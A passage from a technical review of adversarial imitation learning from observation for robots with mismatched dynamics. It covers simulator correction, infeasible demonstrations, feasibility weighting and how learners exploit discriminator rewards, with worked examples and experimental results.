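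The two state spaces must also contain the same variables, and it helps if those variables describe the motion rather than the motor. If the state included the electric current in each motor, two robots with different motors would have different states even when they moved identically. The discriminator could then identify the learner by its current, and leaving out the actions would help little.

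In the experiments in *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (2021), GAIfO was very sensitive even to irrelevant differences between the demonstrator's surroundings and the imitator's, despite strong regularisation, which limits how closely the discriminator can fit its data.

Different bodies violate the requirement more severely. A person and a robot may both have knees, but the same knee angle puts their feet in different places. If a person's 0.9 m leg swings 20° either side of vertical, the foot travels about 0.62 m from back to front. A robot with 0.6 m legs that copies the angles moves its foot only 0.41 m. To match the person's stride length, it has to swing each leg about 31° either side of vertical.

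Someone therefore has to decide which aspects of the motion to preserve. One option is *retargeting*, which converts the recording into states of the learner's body before training. For a robot, this can mean finding joint angles that put its feet at suitably scaled positions. The other option is to give the discriminator only features that mean the same thing for both bodies, such as the fingertip-to-target vector in Merel and colleagues' arm experiment. A designer can choose these features by hand, or a network can learn them.

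Neither option makes the transitions achievable. A robot may be able to reach a retargeted pose but lack the torque for the demonstrated movement into it. *AMP* (2021), which trains simulated characters on motion clips, notes that a human actor's transitions may be physically impossible for the character. Its discriminator was still an effective objective for a wide range of movements, so imitation can be useful without an exact match.

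### Correcting a simulator by matching transitions

Transition matching can also compensate for differences between a simulator and a robot. A policy that works in simulation may fail on the robot because the simulated motors, masses or friction are slightly wrong. In *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch*, Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020) introduced generative adversarial reinforced action transformation (GARAT). It treats the target environment, where the policy has to work, as the expert and the simulator as the learner.

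GARAT doesn't change the simulator's code. It places a second policy, the action transformer $\pi_g$, between the robot's policy and the simulator. The transformer receives the state $s$ and the robot's command $a$, and it sends a substitute action $\tilde a$ to the simulator. From the point of view of the robot's policy, the dynamics become

$$P_g(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{\tilde a} \pi_g(\tilde a \mid s,a)\,P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,\tilde a).$$

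The discriminator receives the triple $(s,a,s')$. It needs the command $a$, because the aim is to reproduce the effect of each command. The hidden action is $\tilde a$, which exists only in the simulator and so can't appear in a recording from the target. This makes the task a case of imitation from observation, with the pair $(s,a)$ as the transformer's state. Training has three stages:

1. The robot's policy acts in the target environment, and the researchers record the triples.
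2. The same policy acts in the simulator through the transformer. The transformer and the discriminator then train as in GAIfO, with the recorded triples as the expert's data. This stage repeats 50 times.
3. The robot's policy trains again in the corrected simulator. If it still performs poorly in the target environment, the process starts over.

Suppose that, on the line, the simulator has a gain of 1 and the real robot has a gain of 0.5. A command of 1 moves the robot by 0.5, so the transformer learns to replace 1 with 0.5. In the corrected simulator, the policy then learns to send 2 to move by 1, which is also the right command for the real robot.

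Desai and colleagues' derivation closely follows that of GAIfO. It assumes that some transformer reproduces the target's dynamics perfectly for every state and command, which is a stricter form of the matching condition. But the recordings cover only the states and commands that the old policy used. A retrained policy may well use others, for which the correction may be wrong. Desai and colleagues warn of this, and returning to stage 1 for new data is a partial remedy.

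GARAT's main baseline was grounded action transformation (GAT), an earlier supervised learning method. GAT predicts the next state in the target environment, then uses an inverse dynamics model to find a simulator action that leads to it. On a pendulum about 20 times heavier in the target environment than in the simulator, GARAT predicted single steps about as accurately from one recorded trajectory as GAT did from 100.

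The most relevant test for motors used Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with two simulators. Motor torque is proportional to current in the simpler simulator, but the relation is non-linear in the more accurate one, which engineers had fitted to the real robot. With 1,000 transitions from the accurate simulator, GARAT produced a policy that reached over 80% of the best performance there. GAT, the next best method, reached at most 50% with ten times as much data.

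The remaining tests changed mass, friction or gravity. In most of them, GARAT needed only a few thousand target transitions to perform as well as a policy trained directly in the target environment on a million transitions. It beat the earlier methods everywhere except on a Hopper with slightly higher foot friction, where most methods did well.

The Minitaur result is good evidence that transition matching can compensate for a realistic difference between motors, although the target was always another simulator. GARAT's advantage over GAT doesn't measure the value of leaving out an expert's actions, because neither method had substitute actions to learn from.

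### Few direct comparisons

The clearest test would change only the learner's motors and train the same kind of discriminator with and without the expert's actions, but such a test is hard to find. In the closest study, by Gangwani and Peng, GAIL and a related method generally did worse with expert actions than the study's own method did without them. The algorithms also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the actions, and the experiments changed gravity, body density and joint friction rather than the motors.

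In *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) tested several GAIL variants with and without expert actions, under varying gravity or mass. They wanted one policy that works across a range of conditions, so they recorded a separate expert in each of the learner's training environments. Their own method still performed well without actions. But the learner always had some demonstrations from its own dynamics, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when all the expert's actions are wrong for the learner.

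Other studies of mismatched agents leave out one side of the comparison. Gangwani and colleagues varied mass, gravity and joint friction but withheld the expert's actions from every method they compared. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests experts and learners with different sets of actions and reports learning up to 64% faster than its baselines. Its method infers the expert's actions and uses them to guide Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, instead of training a discriminator.

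The case for leaving out actions is therefore mostly mathematical. It is convincing without an experiment when the difference is large, such as a halved gain or a reversed motor. It is less clear when the difference is small, because if the learner's motors are only 5% weaker, the expert's actions are nearly right and may help the learner find a good policy sooner. Nobody seems to have measured how large the difference must be before using the actions does more harm than good.

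An experiment on this would have to keep the expert's movements small enough for the learner's motors to reproduce. Burnwal and colleagues give a slow robot imitating a fast one as a case where demonstrations with actions fail, but demonstrations with only transitions can fail there too. Suppose the learner on the line can't take an action larger than 1 in either direction. With a gain of 0.5, it moves at most 0.5 per step, so it can't match the expert's step from 0 to 1. The best transition discriminator then gives a reward of 0 to every move the learner can make, so a step to 0.5 earns no more than a step to −0.5.

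## What happens when the expert's transitions are impossible for the learner?

If the learner's motor is too weak to make the expert's step from 0 to 1, that transition is infeasible for the learner. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) defines a transition $(s,s')$ as feasible if some action of the learner leads from $s$ to $s'$. When outcomes are random, the action only has to reach $s'$ with a probability above zero. Taken literally, this condition rules out almost nothing for a robot with Gaussian motor noise, because even a ten-metre jump has some tiny probability, so feasibility for noisy robots is a matter of degree.

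Gangwani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid. The expert moves diagonally from the bottom-left corner to the top-right corner, while the learner can move only horizontally or vertically. By alternating horizontal and vertical steps, the learner can pass through every cell the expert visited, along with some neighbouring cells. But the two agents share no transitions, because all of the expert's steps are diagonal and none of the learner's are.

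On a grid of five by five cells, the expert needs four moves and the learner eight. The learner could climb the staircase, or it could follow the bottom edge and then the right-hand edge. If every cell or move on a route counts equally, the Jensen-Shannon divergences from the expert are:

| Learner's route | Single cells | Consecutive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Along the edges | 0.49 | 0.69 |

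With pairs, the divergence is at its maximum of ln 2 for every route the learner could take, so GAIfO's objective does not favor the staircase. As with the weak motor, the best discriminator's reward $-\log(1-D)$ is 0 for every move the learner can make.

A real discriminator starts out less certain. Early in training, it may give slightly higher outputs to moves up and to the right because they resemble the expert's. The learner can use this difference to improve for a while, but further training removes it. Let $z$ be the network's raw output, so that $D = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two learner moves with $z=-1$ and $z=-2$ earn rewards of 0.31 and 0.13. If further training multiplies both values of $z$ by ten, to $-10$ and $-20$, both rewards fall below 0.0001. The better move still earns more, but the difference is too small to learn from.

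With $\log D$ as the reward, the two moves would receive different rewards, and the gap between them would grow from 0.8 to 10. But the size of that gap would depend on how the network extrapolates, since the data only label both moves as the learner's. Regularising the discriminator makes its confidence rise more slowly, but does not make the expert's moves any more feasible for the learner.

### When only some of the demonstrations are impossible

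Most recordings are less extreme than the grid, with some transitions that the learner can make and some that it can't. In theory, GAIfO copes well with such a mixture. Suppose that a share $u$ of the expert's occupancy is infeasible, and that the rest, rescaled to sum to 1, is an occupancy $\rho_F$ that the learner could produce. The learner then minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence by matching $\rho_F$ exactly. It does best by covering all the feasible transitions, and because the divergence is convex, it does best to cover them in the expert's proportions. At that point the best discriminator has the same output on every transition the learner makes:

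$$D^* = \frac{(1-u)\rho_F}{(1-u)\rho_F + \rho_F} = \frac{1-u}{2-u}.$$

If 60% of the expert's transitions are infeasible, $D^*$ is 0.29 and the reward is 0.34, while a transition that appears in no demonstration earns 0. A perfect discriminator would therefore steer the learner towards the demonstrations it can follow, without anyone having to remove the others.

This result can break down in practice for two reasons. Neural networks give similar outputs to similar inputs, so if half of the recorded people lunge faster than the robot can, the discriminator learns to associate speed with the expert and rewards the robot for moving too fast. The feasible transitions may also fail to form complete trajectories. If an expert jumps a ditch and walks on, a learner that can't jump will never reach the far side, even though it could take each of the expert's steps there.

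### Imitating the learner's own best attempts

One remedy is Gangwani and Peng's indirect imitation learning (I2L). It keeps the learner's own trajectories that come closest to the expert's states and trains the learner to imitate those instead of the expert's. Every transition in them is feasible because the learner has already produced it.

I2L measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In the earlier example of the weak motor, the expert lands at 1 and the learner can land at 0.5 or −0.5. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the landing points is ln 2 in both cases, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. It is therefore smaller when the learner steps in the right direction but falls short than when it steps in the wrong direction.

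Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner acts and records whole trajectories, including its own actions.
2. A network called the critic learns to give high scores to the expert's states and low scores to those in a buffer of saved trajectories. A limit on how fast its output can change makes the difference between the two average scores an estimate of the Wasserstein distance.
3. Each new trajectory gets the average score of its states. If that exceeds the lowest score in the buffer, the new trajectory replaces the old one. The buffer holds five.
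4. A discriminator learns to distinguish the buffer's state-action pairs from the learner's current ones, and the learner trains on the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$.

Step 4 is *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), a relative of GAIL whose discriminator includes the policy's action probabilities. AIRL requires actions, which are available here because the learner produced them.

Gangwani and Peng justify the detour with a lower bound. Let $f(s,a)$ be the function that AIRL learns, $\rho_B$ the buffer's occupancy, and $L$ the fastest rate at which $f$ can change. Then

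$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f(s,a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\rho_B}[f(s,a)] - L\,W_1(\rho_E,\rho_B),$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. The left side needs the expert's actions. The first term on the right needs only the buffer's, and improving the buffer shrinks the second. The distance in the bound is between state-action pairs, though, and the critic can compare only states, so I2L optimises something slightly different from what the bound describes.

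For the tests, Gangwani and Peng recorded a single demonstration of 1,000 states in standard physics and trained the learner in changed physics. They halved gravity, doubled the body's density or tripled the friction in its joints, one change at a time. The scores are averages over eight runs:

| Task | GAIfO, same physics | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, same physics | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
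| HalfCheetah | 5,082 | 1,518 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
| Walker2d | 3,122 | 2,995 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 1,683 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 594 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

On HalfCheetah, GAIfO lost 70% of its score at half gravity and I2L lost 21%. I2L still scored 4,155, so GAIfO's loss can't be mainly because lower gravity put high scores out of reach. GAIfO did even worse when the density was doubled, scoring −234 on HalfCheetah while I2L scored 3,975. GAIfO also dropped to 378 on Walker2d and 440 on Hopper.

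GAIfO still scored well in some cases when the physics changed. On Walker2d, it lost only 4% at half gravity, a smaller share than I2L lost. With tripled friction, it scored 3,858 on Walker2d, more than in the original physics, but fell to 876 on Hopper and 380 on Ant. With doubled density, it scored 3,667 on Ant, slightly more than in the original physics. Behavioral cloning from observation failed in nearly every other setting but did well on Ant with and without the extra density, so doubling the density probably left most of the expert's transitions possible for the learner.

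The fact that the physics has changed isn't enough to predict how much performance the learner will lose. At half gravity, some of the expert's transitions are impossible for the learner, because in mid-air the expert's centre of mass accelerates downwards at 9.8 m/s² and the learner's at 4.9 m/s², whatever the motors do. Yet Hopper, which spends part of every hop in the air, lost only a fifth of its score. Gangwani and Peng did not measure how many transitions were impossible in each setting, so we can't tell from the scores how performance depends on that number.

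Changing the discriminator's input did not solve the problem. GAIL and AIRL generally scored lower than I2L when given the expert's actions. A discriminator that receives single states can't detect an impossible step between two states, but GAIL with this input still fell from 5,974 to 923 on HalfCheetah when the density doubled.

I2L depends on the trajectories the learner happens to produce. If none of the early ones comes near the expert's states, the buffer holds only the best of these poor trajectories, and the learner imitates them. The search can still progress because the policy is stochastic and better trajectories keep replacing worse ones. The buffer's size made little difference on HalfCheetah at half gravity. Saving one trajectory worked well, and saving 50 did little harm.

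### An advisor that takes the nearest possible step

I2L scores whole trajectories, so a run that starts perfectly and ends in a fall may never enter the buffer. Gangwani and colleagues built advisor-augmented imitation learning from observations (AILO), which works on individual steps. Its second policy, the *advisor*, takes a state the expert visited and picks the action that would bring the learner closest to the expert's next state.

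On the grid, a step right or up from a diagonal cell leaves the learner one cell away from the expert's next position, while a step left or down leaves it about 2.24 cells away. The advisor therefore recommends right or up. It was not trained on cells off the diagonal, so it may recommend anything there.

AILO trains the advisor to maximise the average of a score that falls gradually with distance from the expert's data. The more obvious objective is the average of $\log \rho_E(s,s')$, the log of how often the expert makes the advisor's transitions, but this is $-\infty$ for every advisor if the expert never makes any of the transitions open to the learner. AILO's score comes from *random expert distillation*, in which one network is trained to reproduce the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on the expert's transitions. The trained network's error is small on those transitions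 and larger elsewhere. The score is $e^{-\lambda \times \text{squared error}}$, so it is close to 1 for transitions like the expert's and approaches 0 for very different ones.

After fitting this score to the recordings, AILO repeats four steps:

1. The learner acts in its own environment.
2. A reward network learns to give higher values to the expert's states paired with the advisor's actions than to the learner's own state-action pairs.
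3. The learner trains on these values as rewards, with a bonus for randomness.
4. The advisor becomes more likely to choose actions that produced high-scoring transitions.

Training the advisor directly would require placing the robot in each recorded state and trying actions there. This is easy in some simulators but rarely possible with a physical robot. AILO instead reweights the learner's own experience. A state that the expert visits three times as often as the learner does is weighted three times as heavily, and a similar factor corrects for the difference between the advisor's and learner's action probabilities.

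The learner still can't match its new target perfectly on the grid, because the target contains only diagonal cells and four of the nine cells on a staircase are off the diagonal. But the staircase now overlaps with the target. If the advisor always steps right, the divergence from the target is 0.22 for the staircase and 0.57 for the route along the edges, so the objective favours the staircase.

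The learner also has to return to the expert's states, something the advisor is never trained to do. On a HalfCheetah with doubled mass, the advisor alone scored 19% of what the expert scored in its own environment, and the learner trained on the advisor's advice scored 57%. With doubled joint friction, they scored 27% and 82%.

Gangwani and colleagues tested AILO on five simulated bodies under three separate conditions (doubled mass, halved gravity and doubled joint friction), with six runs for each of the 15 cases. AILO learned noticeably faster than the other methods in 8 cases, including all three with HalfCheetah, and roughly matched the best of them in most of the rest. GAIfO learned nothing useful on Walker with doubled mass and was unstable on HalfCheetah with doubled mass or friction. No method made much progress on Ant with halved gravity or Humanoid with doubled mass in the time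 allowed.

VAIL, the stronger of the two rivals, is a version of GAIL that limits how much information the discriminator can take from its input. Here it received single states and beat GAIfO in several cases, which seems to conflict with the failure of single states on I2L's heavy HalfCheetah. VAIL's information limit, which GAIfO lacked, may explain the difference, although Gangwani and colleagues gave all the methods the same gradient penalty, which separately limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change. Because VAIL and GAIfO also received different inputs, the comparison can't separate the effect of the input from that of the information limit.

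### Training for an environment the learner can't visit

The same mismatch can arise in the opposite direction, when the expert's recordings come from the robot that will eventually run the policy but training takes place in an inaccurate simulator. The expert's transitions are feasible on the robot but may be infeasible in the simulator. A learner that adapts perfectly to the simulator, as I2L and AILO try to do, then learns a policy suited to the simulator's dynamics rather than the robot's.

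*Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022) adds an opponent to GAIfO to handle this case. At each step in the simulator, the learner's action takes effect with probability $\alpha$; otherwise, the opponent's action does. The opponent trains to minimize the learner's total reward, and the discriminator trains on the resulting transitions as usual. A learner that imitates well despite this interference should also tolerate some error in the simulator. Unlike GARAT, which corrects the simulator with data from the target environment, this method leaves the simulator unchanged.

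For a fixed opponent $\pi_O$, the learner in effect trains in the dynamics

$$P_\alpha(s' \mid s,a) = \alpha\,P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a) + (1-\alpha)\sum_b \pi_O(b \mid s)\,P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,b).$$

Viano and colleagues choose $\alpha$ so that some opponent could create the real dynamics. The learner then prepares for the worst case in a set of dynamics that includes the real robot's.

The condition is strict because the opponent can use only moves that the simulator already allows. If the simulator has no diagonal steps, for example, the opponent can't move diagonally. If the simulator and robot are both deterministic and differ in where an action leads, the family includes the robot only at $\alpha = 0$, when the learner has no control. The simulated robots in Viano and colleagues' main tests are of this kind, apart from any randomness in the policies. The guarantee doesn't apply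 to them, so any benefit there must come from general robustness.

The experiments used five tasks, with ten demonstrations and three runs per setting. Policies were trained in simulators whose mass or joint friction was between half and double that of the "real" environment, which was itself a simulator with standard settings. With the best $\alpha$ for each case, the robust policies transferred better than GAIfO's. Useful values of $\alpha$ were between 0.90 and 1, and too strong an opponent made the learner overcautious.

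Viano and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by testing the trained policies in the real environment, so the method needs some access to it. Choosing the best of eight values, one of which is plain GAIfO, also biases the comparison towards the robust version, especially with only three runs. They checked for this bias in a separate experiment, in which an agent crosses a square while random pushes drive it towards a low-reward centre, and found that the bias did not explain the improvement.

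### Choosing which demonstrations to follow

I2L and AILO make the learner follow the expert as closely as the learner's body allows. This can be the wrong aim when there are many demonstrators. Cao and colleagues give the example of an arm with seven movable joints that puts a book on a shelf, sometimes reaching over the books already there and sometimes around them. An arm limited to three joints can reach over the books but not around them, so it may hit them if it follows a recording of the arm reaching around as closely as it can.

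*State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) introduced SAIL, a method for learning from experts whose dynamics differ from the learner's. One network predicts the expert's next state, and an inverse dynamics model finds an action that should take the learner there. The policy is trained to stay close to that action and is also rewarded for matching the distribution of the expert's individual states, as measured by Wasserstein distance. SAIL performed best in all six tests with ant-like and swimming robots whose weight or limbs had been altered. It also let a point mass and a four-legged robot each learn to cross a maze from the other's demonstrations.

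Cao and colleagues then gave SAIL mostly infeasible demonstrations. In three of their four simulated tasks, two demonstrators similar to the learner provided 50 recordings each, and two very different ones provided 500 each. SAIL did worse than GAIL, which they attributed to SAIL following the recorded sequences more closely. This result is compatible with SAIL's success with one suitable expert, since that setting contained nothing it should have ignored.

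Cao and colleagues' own method estimates the feasibility of each demonstration before imitation begins:

1. A separate policy practises following each recording from its first state, with a penalty at every step for its distance from the recorded position.
2. The discounted sum of penalties gives each recording a total $R$, which is 0 if the policy follows it perfectly and negative otherwise.
3. The recording receives the weight $w = e^{(R-R_{\max})/\sigma}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the best total among the recordings and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
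4. GAIfO trains as usual, but draws the expert's transitions in proportion to their weights.

With $\sigma = 2$, recordings with totals of −1 and −5 get weights of 1 and 0.14. All the transitions in a recording share its weight. A separate weight for each step would be unfair, because a learner that strays at step 10 is probably still off course at step 50, even if step 50 is easy. But a shared weight means one impossible jump can remove the useful steps before it.

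The practice in step 1 took about 500,000 time steps, compared with 70 million for the imitation that followed. The method had the highest average score on all four tasks, but on two of them its lead over earlier weighting based on an inverse dynamics model could have been due to chance. It also did best when a physical robot arm placed the book, though Cao and colleagues used a different imitation method for step 4 in that test. Adding more recordings from very different demonstrators still lowered every method's score, including theirs.

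Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations*, object that a single practice policy can't follow demonstrators who behave differently in the same state. If one turns left and another turns right, the policy can't match at least one of them, so a feasible recording gets a low weight. They sort the recordings into groups with similar movements and train a separate GAIfO learner on each group. After training, they weight each expert transition by $1-D(s,s')$. The weight is 0.5 for a transition that the learner reproduces perfectly, where $D=0.5$, and near 0 for one that it never makes, where $D$ is near 1.

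In their experiments, a final learner trained with these weights outperformed one trained with Cao and colleagues' weights. The discriminator is convenient to use because GAIfO already trains one. But a low weight shows only that this learner failed to make the transition, and GAIfO sometimes fails on feasible movements.

Weighting steps by feasibility can also help without a discriminator. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025) infers the robot's actions with an inverse dynamics model, then weights feasible steps more heavily during behavior cloning. It also gives the demonstrator visual feedback, and four people tested the method on a pipette insertion task. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) adds haptic feedback. Preventing bad demonstrations through feedback seems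 better than discounting them later, but it can't improve existing recordings.

### Weights from the learner's experience

*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* estimates feasibility during imitation, without a separate practice phase. Every transition the robot makes is certainly feasible for it. The method, EF-GAIfO, therefore gives more weight to the expert's transitions that resemble the robot's own. Each round works as follows:

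1. The robot acts, and its policy trains on the usual reward, $-\log(1-D)$.
2. A reconstruction network learns to compress the robot's transitions into a few numbers and recover the originals.
3. The same network compresses and recovers the expert's transitions. Unfamiliar ones should come back with larger errors.
4. Each expert transition gets a weight between 0 and 1, depending on its error.
5. The discriminator trains with these weights on the expert's data.

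For the error $e$, the method takes the larger of the squared errors in $s$ and $s'$ for each state variable, then averages over the variables. The weight is

$$w = \frac{\tau_{\text{high}}-e}{\tau_{\text{high}}-\tau_{\text{low}}},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.5, an error of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.75. The thresholds come from percentiles of the errors on the demonstrations, and the percentile rises during training so that more demonstrations count.

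With these weights, the best discriminator becomes $D^* = w\rho_E/(w\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. A transition that the expert and learner make equally often then receives a reward of $\log(1+w)$, which is 0.69 when $w=1$ and 0.13 when $w=0.14$.

The first experiments used a point that moves across a plane towards a goal 8 metres away. The episode ends if the point exceeds a speed limit, so copying a demonstration that is too fast ends in failure. In one setting, ten recordings respected the limit and ten broke it on nearly the same path. In another, there were ten recordings of each of five paths, and only two of the paths were feasible. The comparison included WGAIfO, which adapts a method for weighting imperfect demonstrations. The success rates are averages over 20 trained policies:

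| Setting | EF-GAIfO | WGAIfO | GAIfO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two speeds | 90% | 20% | 15% |
| Five paths | 100% | 20% | 50% |

GAIfO's failures show how far a trained network can be from the ideal discriminator, which would have favoured the feasible recordings without any weighting. The results also have an all-or-nothing pattern that the averages don't show. With two speeds, EF-GAIfO's standard deviation was 30 percentage points, as it would be if 18 of the 20 policies always succeeded and the other two always failed.

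The second set of experiments used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a gripper, which had to walk to an object and pick it up. People recorded 30 demonstrations with a handheld device and deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts that the robot might not manage. A previously trained controller moved the legs, so the new policy only had to choose walking speeds, turning, body tilt and when to close the gripper.

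In simulation, EF-GAIfO picked up the object in 84% to 88% of trials, depending on its position, compared with 35% to 42% for GAIfO. On the real robot, with ten trials in each of four settings, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 70% to 80% of trials and GAIfO in 10% to 20%. Over all 40 trials, EF-GAIfO succeeded 30 times, while GAIfO and WGAIfO succeeded 6 times each. GAIfO often failed because the gripper was misaligned with the object, while WGAIfO tilted the robot so far that the gripper pressed against the ground and couldn't close.

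The difference is far too large to be due to chance in these trials. It is less clear how much of it would remain with other recordings, because these deliberately included difficult movements, and weighting would help less with a cleaner set. EF-GAIfO was also not compared with I2L, AILO or Cao and colleagues' weights. On the diagonal grid, where every demonstration is infeasible, weighting could only choose among impossible steps, and the learner would still need a substitute for them.

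### Untried or impossible?

An untrained robot has made very few transitions, so nearly everything the expert does is unfamiliar to it. EF-GAIfO can therefore mistake a transition that the robot hasn't tried for one that it can't make. The average weights in the point experiments show it doing so:

| Demonstrations | Round 100 | Round 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two speeds, feasible | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Two speeds, infeasible | 0.02 | 0.14 |
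| Five paths, feasible | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Five paths, infeasible | 0.004 | 0.07 |

After 100 rounds, the feasible demonstrations had about a seventh of their full weight. Most of their weights recovered as the learner gained experience. Even early on, they far outweighed the infeasible ones, which was enough to guide the learner correctly.

Recovery isn't guaranteed, because the mistake can sustain itself. A low weight reduces the reward for a movement, so the learner has less reason to try it, and without trying it the learner never gains the experience that would raise the weight. In theory, any weight above zero is enough for recovery. The optimal discriminator outputs 1 for an expert transition that the learner has never made, however small its weight, so the first attempt earns a large reward. A weight of exactly zero removes the transition from the expert's data, so the first attempt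 no longer earns that reward.

Recovery is easier when a movement can be learned gradually. A point that has travelled at 2 m/s will soon reach 2.2 m/s by chance, and the reconstruction network will then handle 2.4 m/s a little better. A jump across a ditch has no such intermediate steps, because a partial jump lands in the ditch. The point experiments include no comparable skill, so their good results are weak evidence that such skills can be learned.

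The rising percentile gives neglected demonstrations another chance, including the infeasible ones. With two speeds, the average weight of the infeasible demonstrations rose ninefold between the two measurements. The thresholds depend on the demonstrations' own errors, so each demonstration's weight depends on how it compares with the others. Nobody knows in advance what share of a typical set of human recordings is infeasible, and a percentile that suits a share of 50% may admit too many infeasible demonstrations if the true share is 90%, or exclude good ones if it is 10%.

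More fundamentally, reconstruction error may not distinguish a feasible movement the robot has never tried from one its motors are too weak to perform, since both can be equally unlike anything it has done. Feasibility can also depend on things outside the robot's body, such as an obstacle or slippery ground, which the reconstruction network doesn't receive as input.

In a simulator, one can test a transition more directly by placing the robot in a recorded state and searching for an action that leads to the next one. Finding such an action shows that the single step is feasible, but a failed search is inconclusive because it may have missed an action that works. Cao and colleagues considered a version of this test in which a policy starts from every recorded state and is trained to reach the next one in a single step. They rejected it because the learner may have no way of reaching some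 of those starting states, such as the far side of the ditch.

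## How can the learner exploit the discriminator, and what prevents it?

A learner that can make all of the expert's transitions may still imitate badly. It maximises a total reward computed from a classifier's output, and it can sometimes raise that total in ways that have little to do with the expert's behaviour. This is *discriminator exploitation*, and it can happen even when the classifier labels every transition correctly.

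### Rewards for staying alive

The simplest exploit is to avoid finishing the task, and it depends on the sign of the reward. GAIfO's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, and the learner receives nothing after an episode ends. In a task that the expert completes in five steps, with a discount of 0.99, a learner that also finishes in five steps, at $D = 0.9$, receives 2.30 per step and 11.3 in total. A learner that circles near the goal forever, at $D = 0.2$, receives only 0.22 per step but 22.3 in total, about twice as much, even though the discriminator correctly gives the circling a low score.

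With $\log D$ as the reward, the bias is the opposite, toward ending the episode early. Suppose the expert walks and never falls. A learner that walks well indefinitely, at $D = 0.9$, loses 0.105 per step, for a discounted total of −10.5. A learner that falls on the first step, at $D = 0.01$, loses only 4.6 because the episode ends there. The sum of the two rewards can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator recognises the learner easily, so most rewards are negative and falling again gives the higher return.

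Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with the best possible discriminator. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner returns from state 2 to state 1 once before it finishes. The discriminator outputs 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With natural logarithms, the reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour.

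This is consistent with the derivation of GAIfO, which assumes that episodes never end. If the occupancy included the time after the goal, 95% of the five-step expert's occupancy would be there, and none of the circling learner's would. Ending the episode at the goal removes this difference from the comparison.

Kostrikov and colleagues' method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, puts it back. An episode that ends leads to an *absorbing state*, which leads only to itself. One extra input is 1 in this state and 0 everywhere else, and the remaining inputs are 0. The expert's recordings get the same addition, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert's episodes end. The return from the last step $T$ becomes

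$$R_T = r(s_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\text{absorbing}}.$$

If the discriminator outputs 0.5 for the absorbing state, finishing in five steps earns a return of 77 instead of 11.3, far more than circling. In the walking example, where the expert never falls, an output of 0.01 for the absorbing state means that a fall adds about −460 to the return under $\log D$. Kostrikov and colleagues let reinforcement learning estimate the absorbing state's value from experience, because using the formula for it directly was much less stable.

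Their discriminator received the expert's actions, but the bias doesn't depend on them. In one test, a simulated arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, with 600 human demonstrations. With a reward of $-\log(1-D)$ and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned the task quickly. In another test, an untrained discriminator output 0.5 for everything, so the learner earned 0.69 per step whatever it did. The learner scored about 1,000 on Hopper, which is a third of the expert's score and about what a robot earns there by just standing. GAIfO's similar score in Yang and colleagues' experiments may therefore involve no imitation.

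The absorbing state has a weakness when an episode can end in several ways. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that a learner may end the episode in the wrong way and still collect most of the reward. A robot that drops a cup enters the same absorbing state as one that shelves it, and only the earlier steps differ. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds the practical objection that adding the absorbing state requires modifying each environment.

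Fixing the length of every episode is easier where the task allows it. A robot that has fallen over then lies there until time runs out. Adding a constant to every reward changes every episode's total by the same amount, so the sign of the rewards no longer matters. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used fixed lengths in seven of its eight tasks for this reason.

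### Cues that have nothing to do with the task

A discriminator can tell the learner from the demonstrator by any difference in its input, including the lighting or the position of an unused object. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) showed that this can make imitation fail. They trained simulated robot arms on 100 human demonstrations per task, with a discriminator that received single frames and no actions. GAIL learned to lift a red block, but failed when they added two more blocks that played no part in the task.

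The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations. Its output approached 1 on those demonstrations but stayed below 0.5 on 25 new demonstrations of the same task, which it classified as the learner's. When Żołna and colleagues started the learner's episodes from the memorised block positions, the discriminator could no longer use those positions to identify the learner, and the learner did much better.

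This isn't strictly exploitation, because the learner can't choose where the blocks start and so can do little to raise its reward. The problem grows as the learner improves, because the real differences in behaviour shrink while the cue from the starting positions remains.

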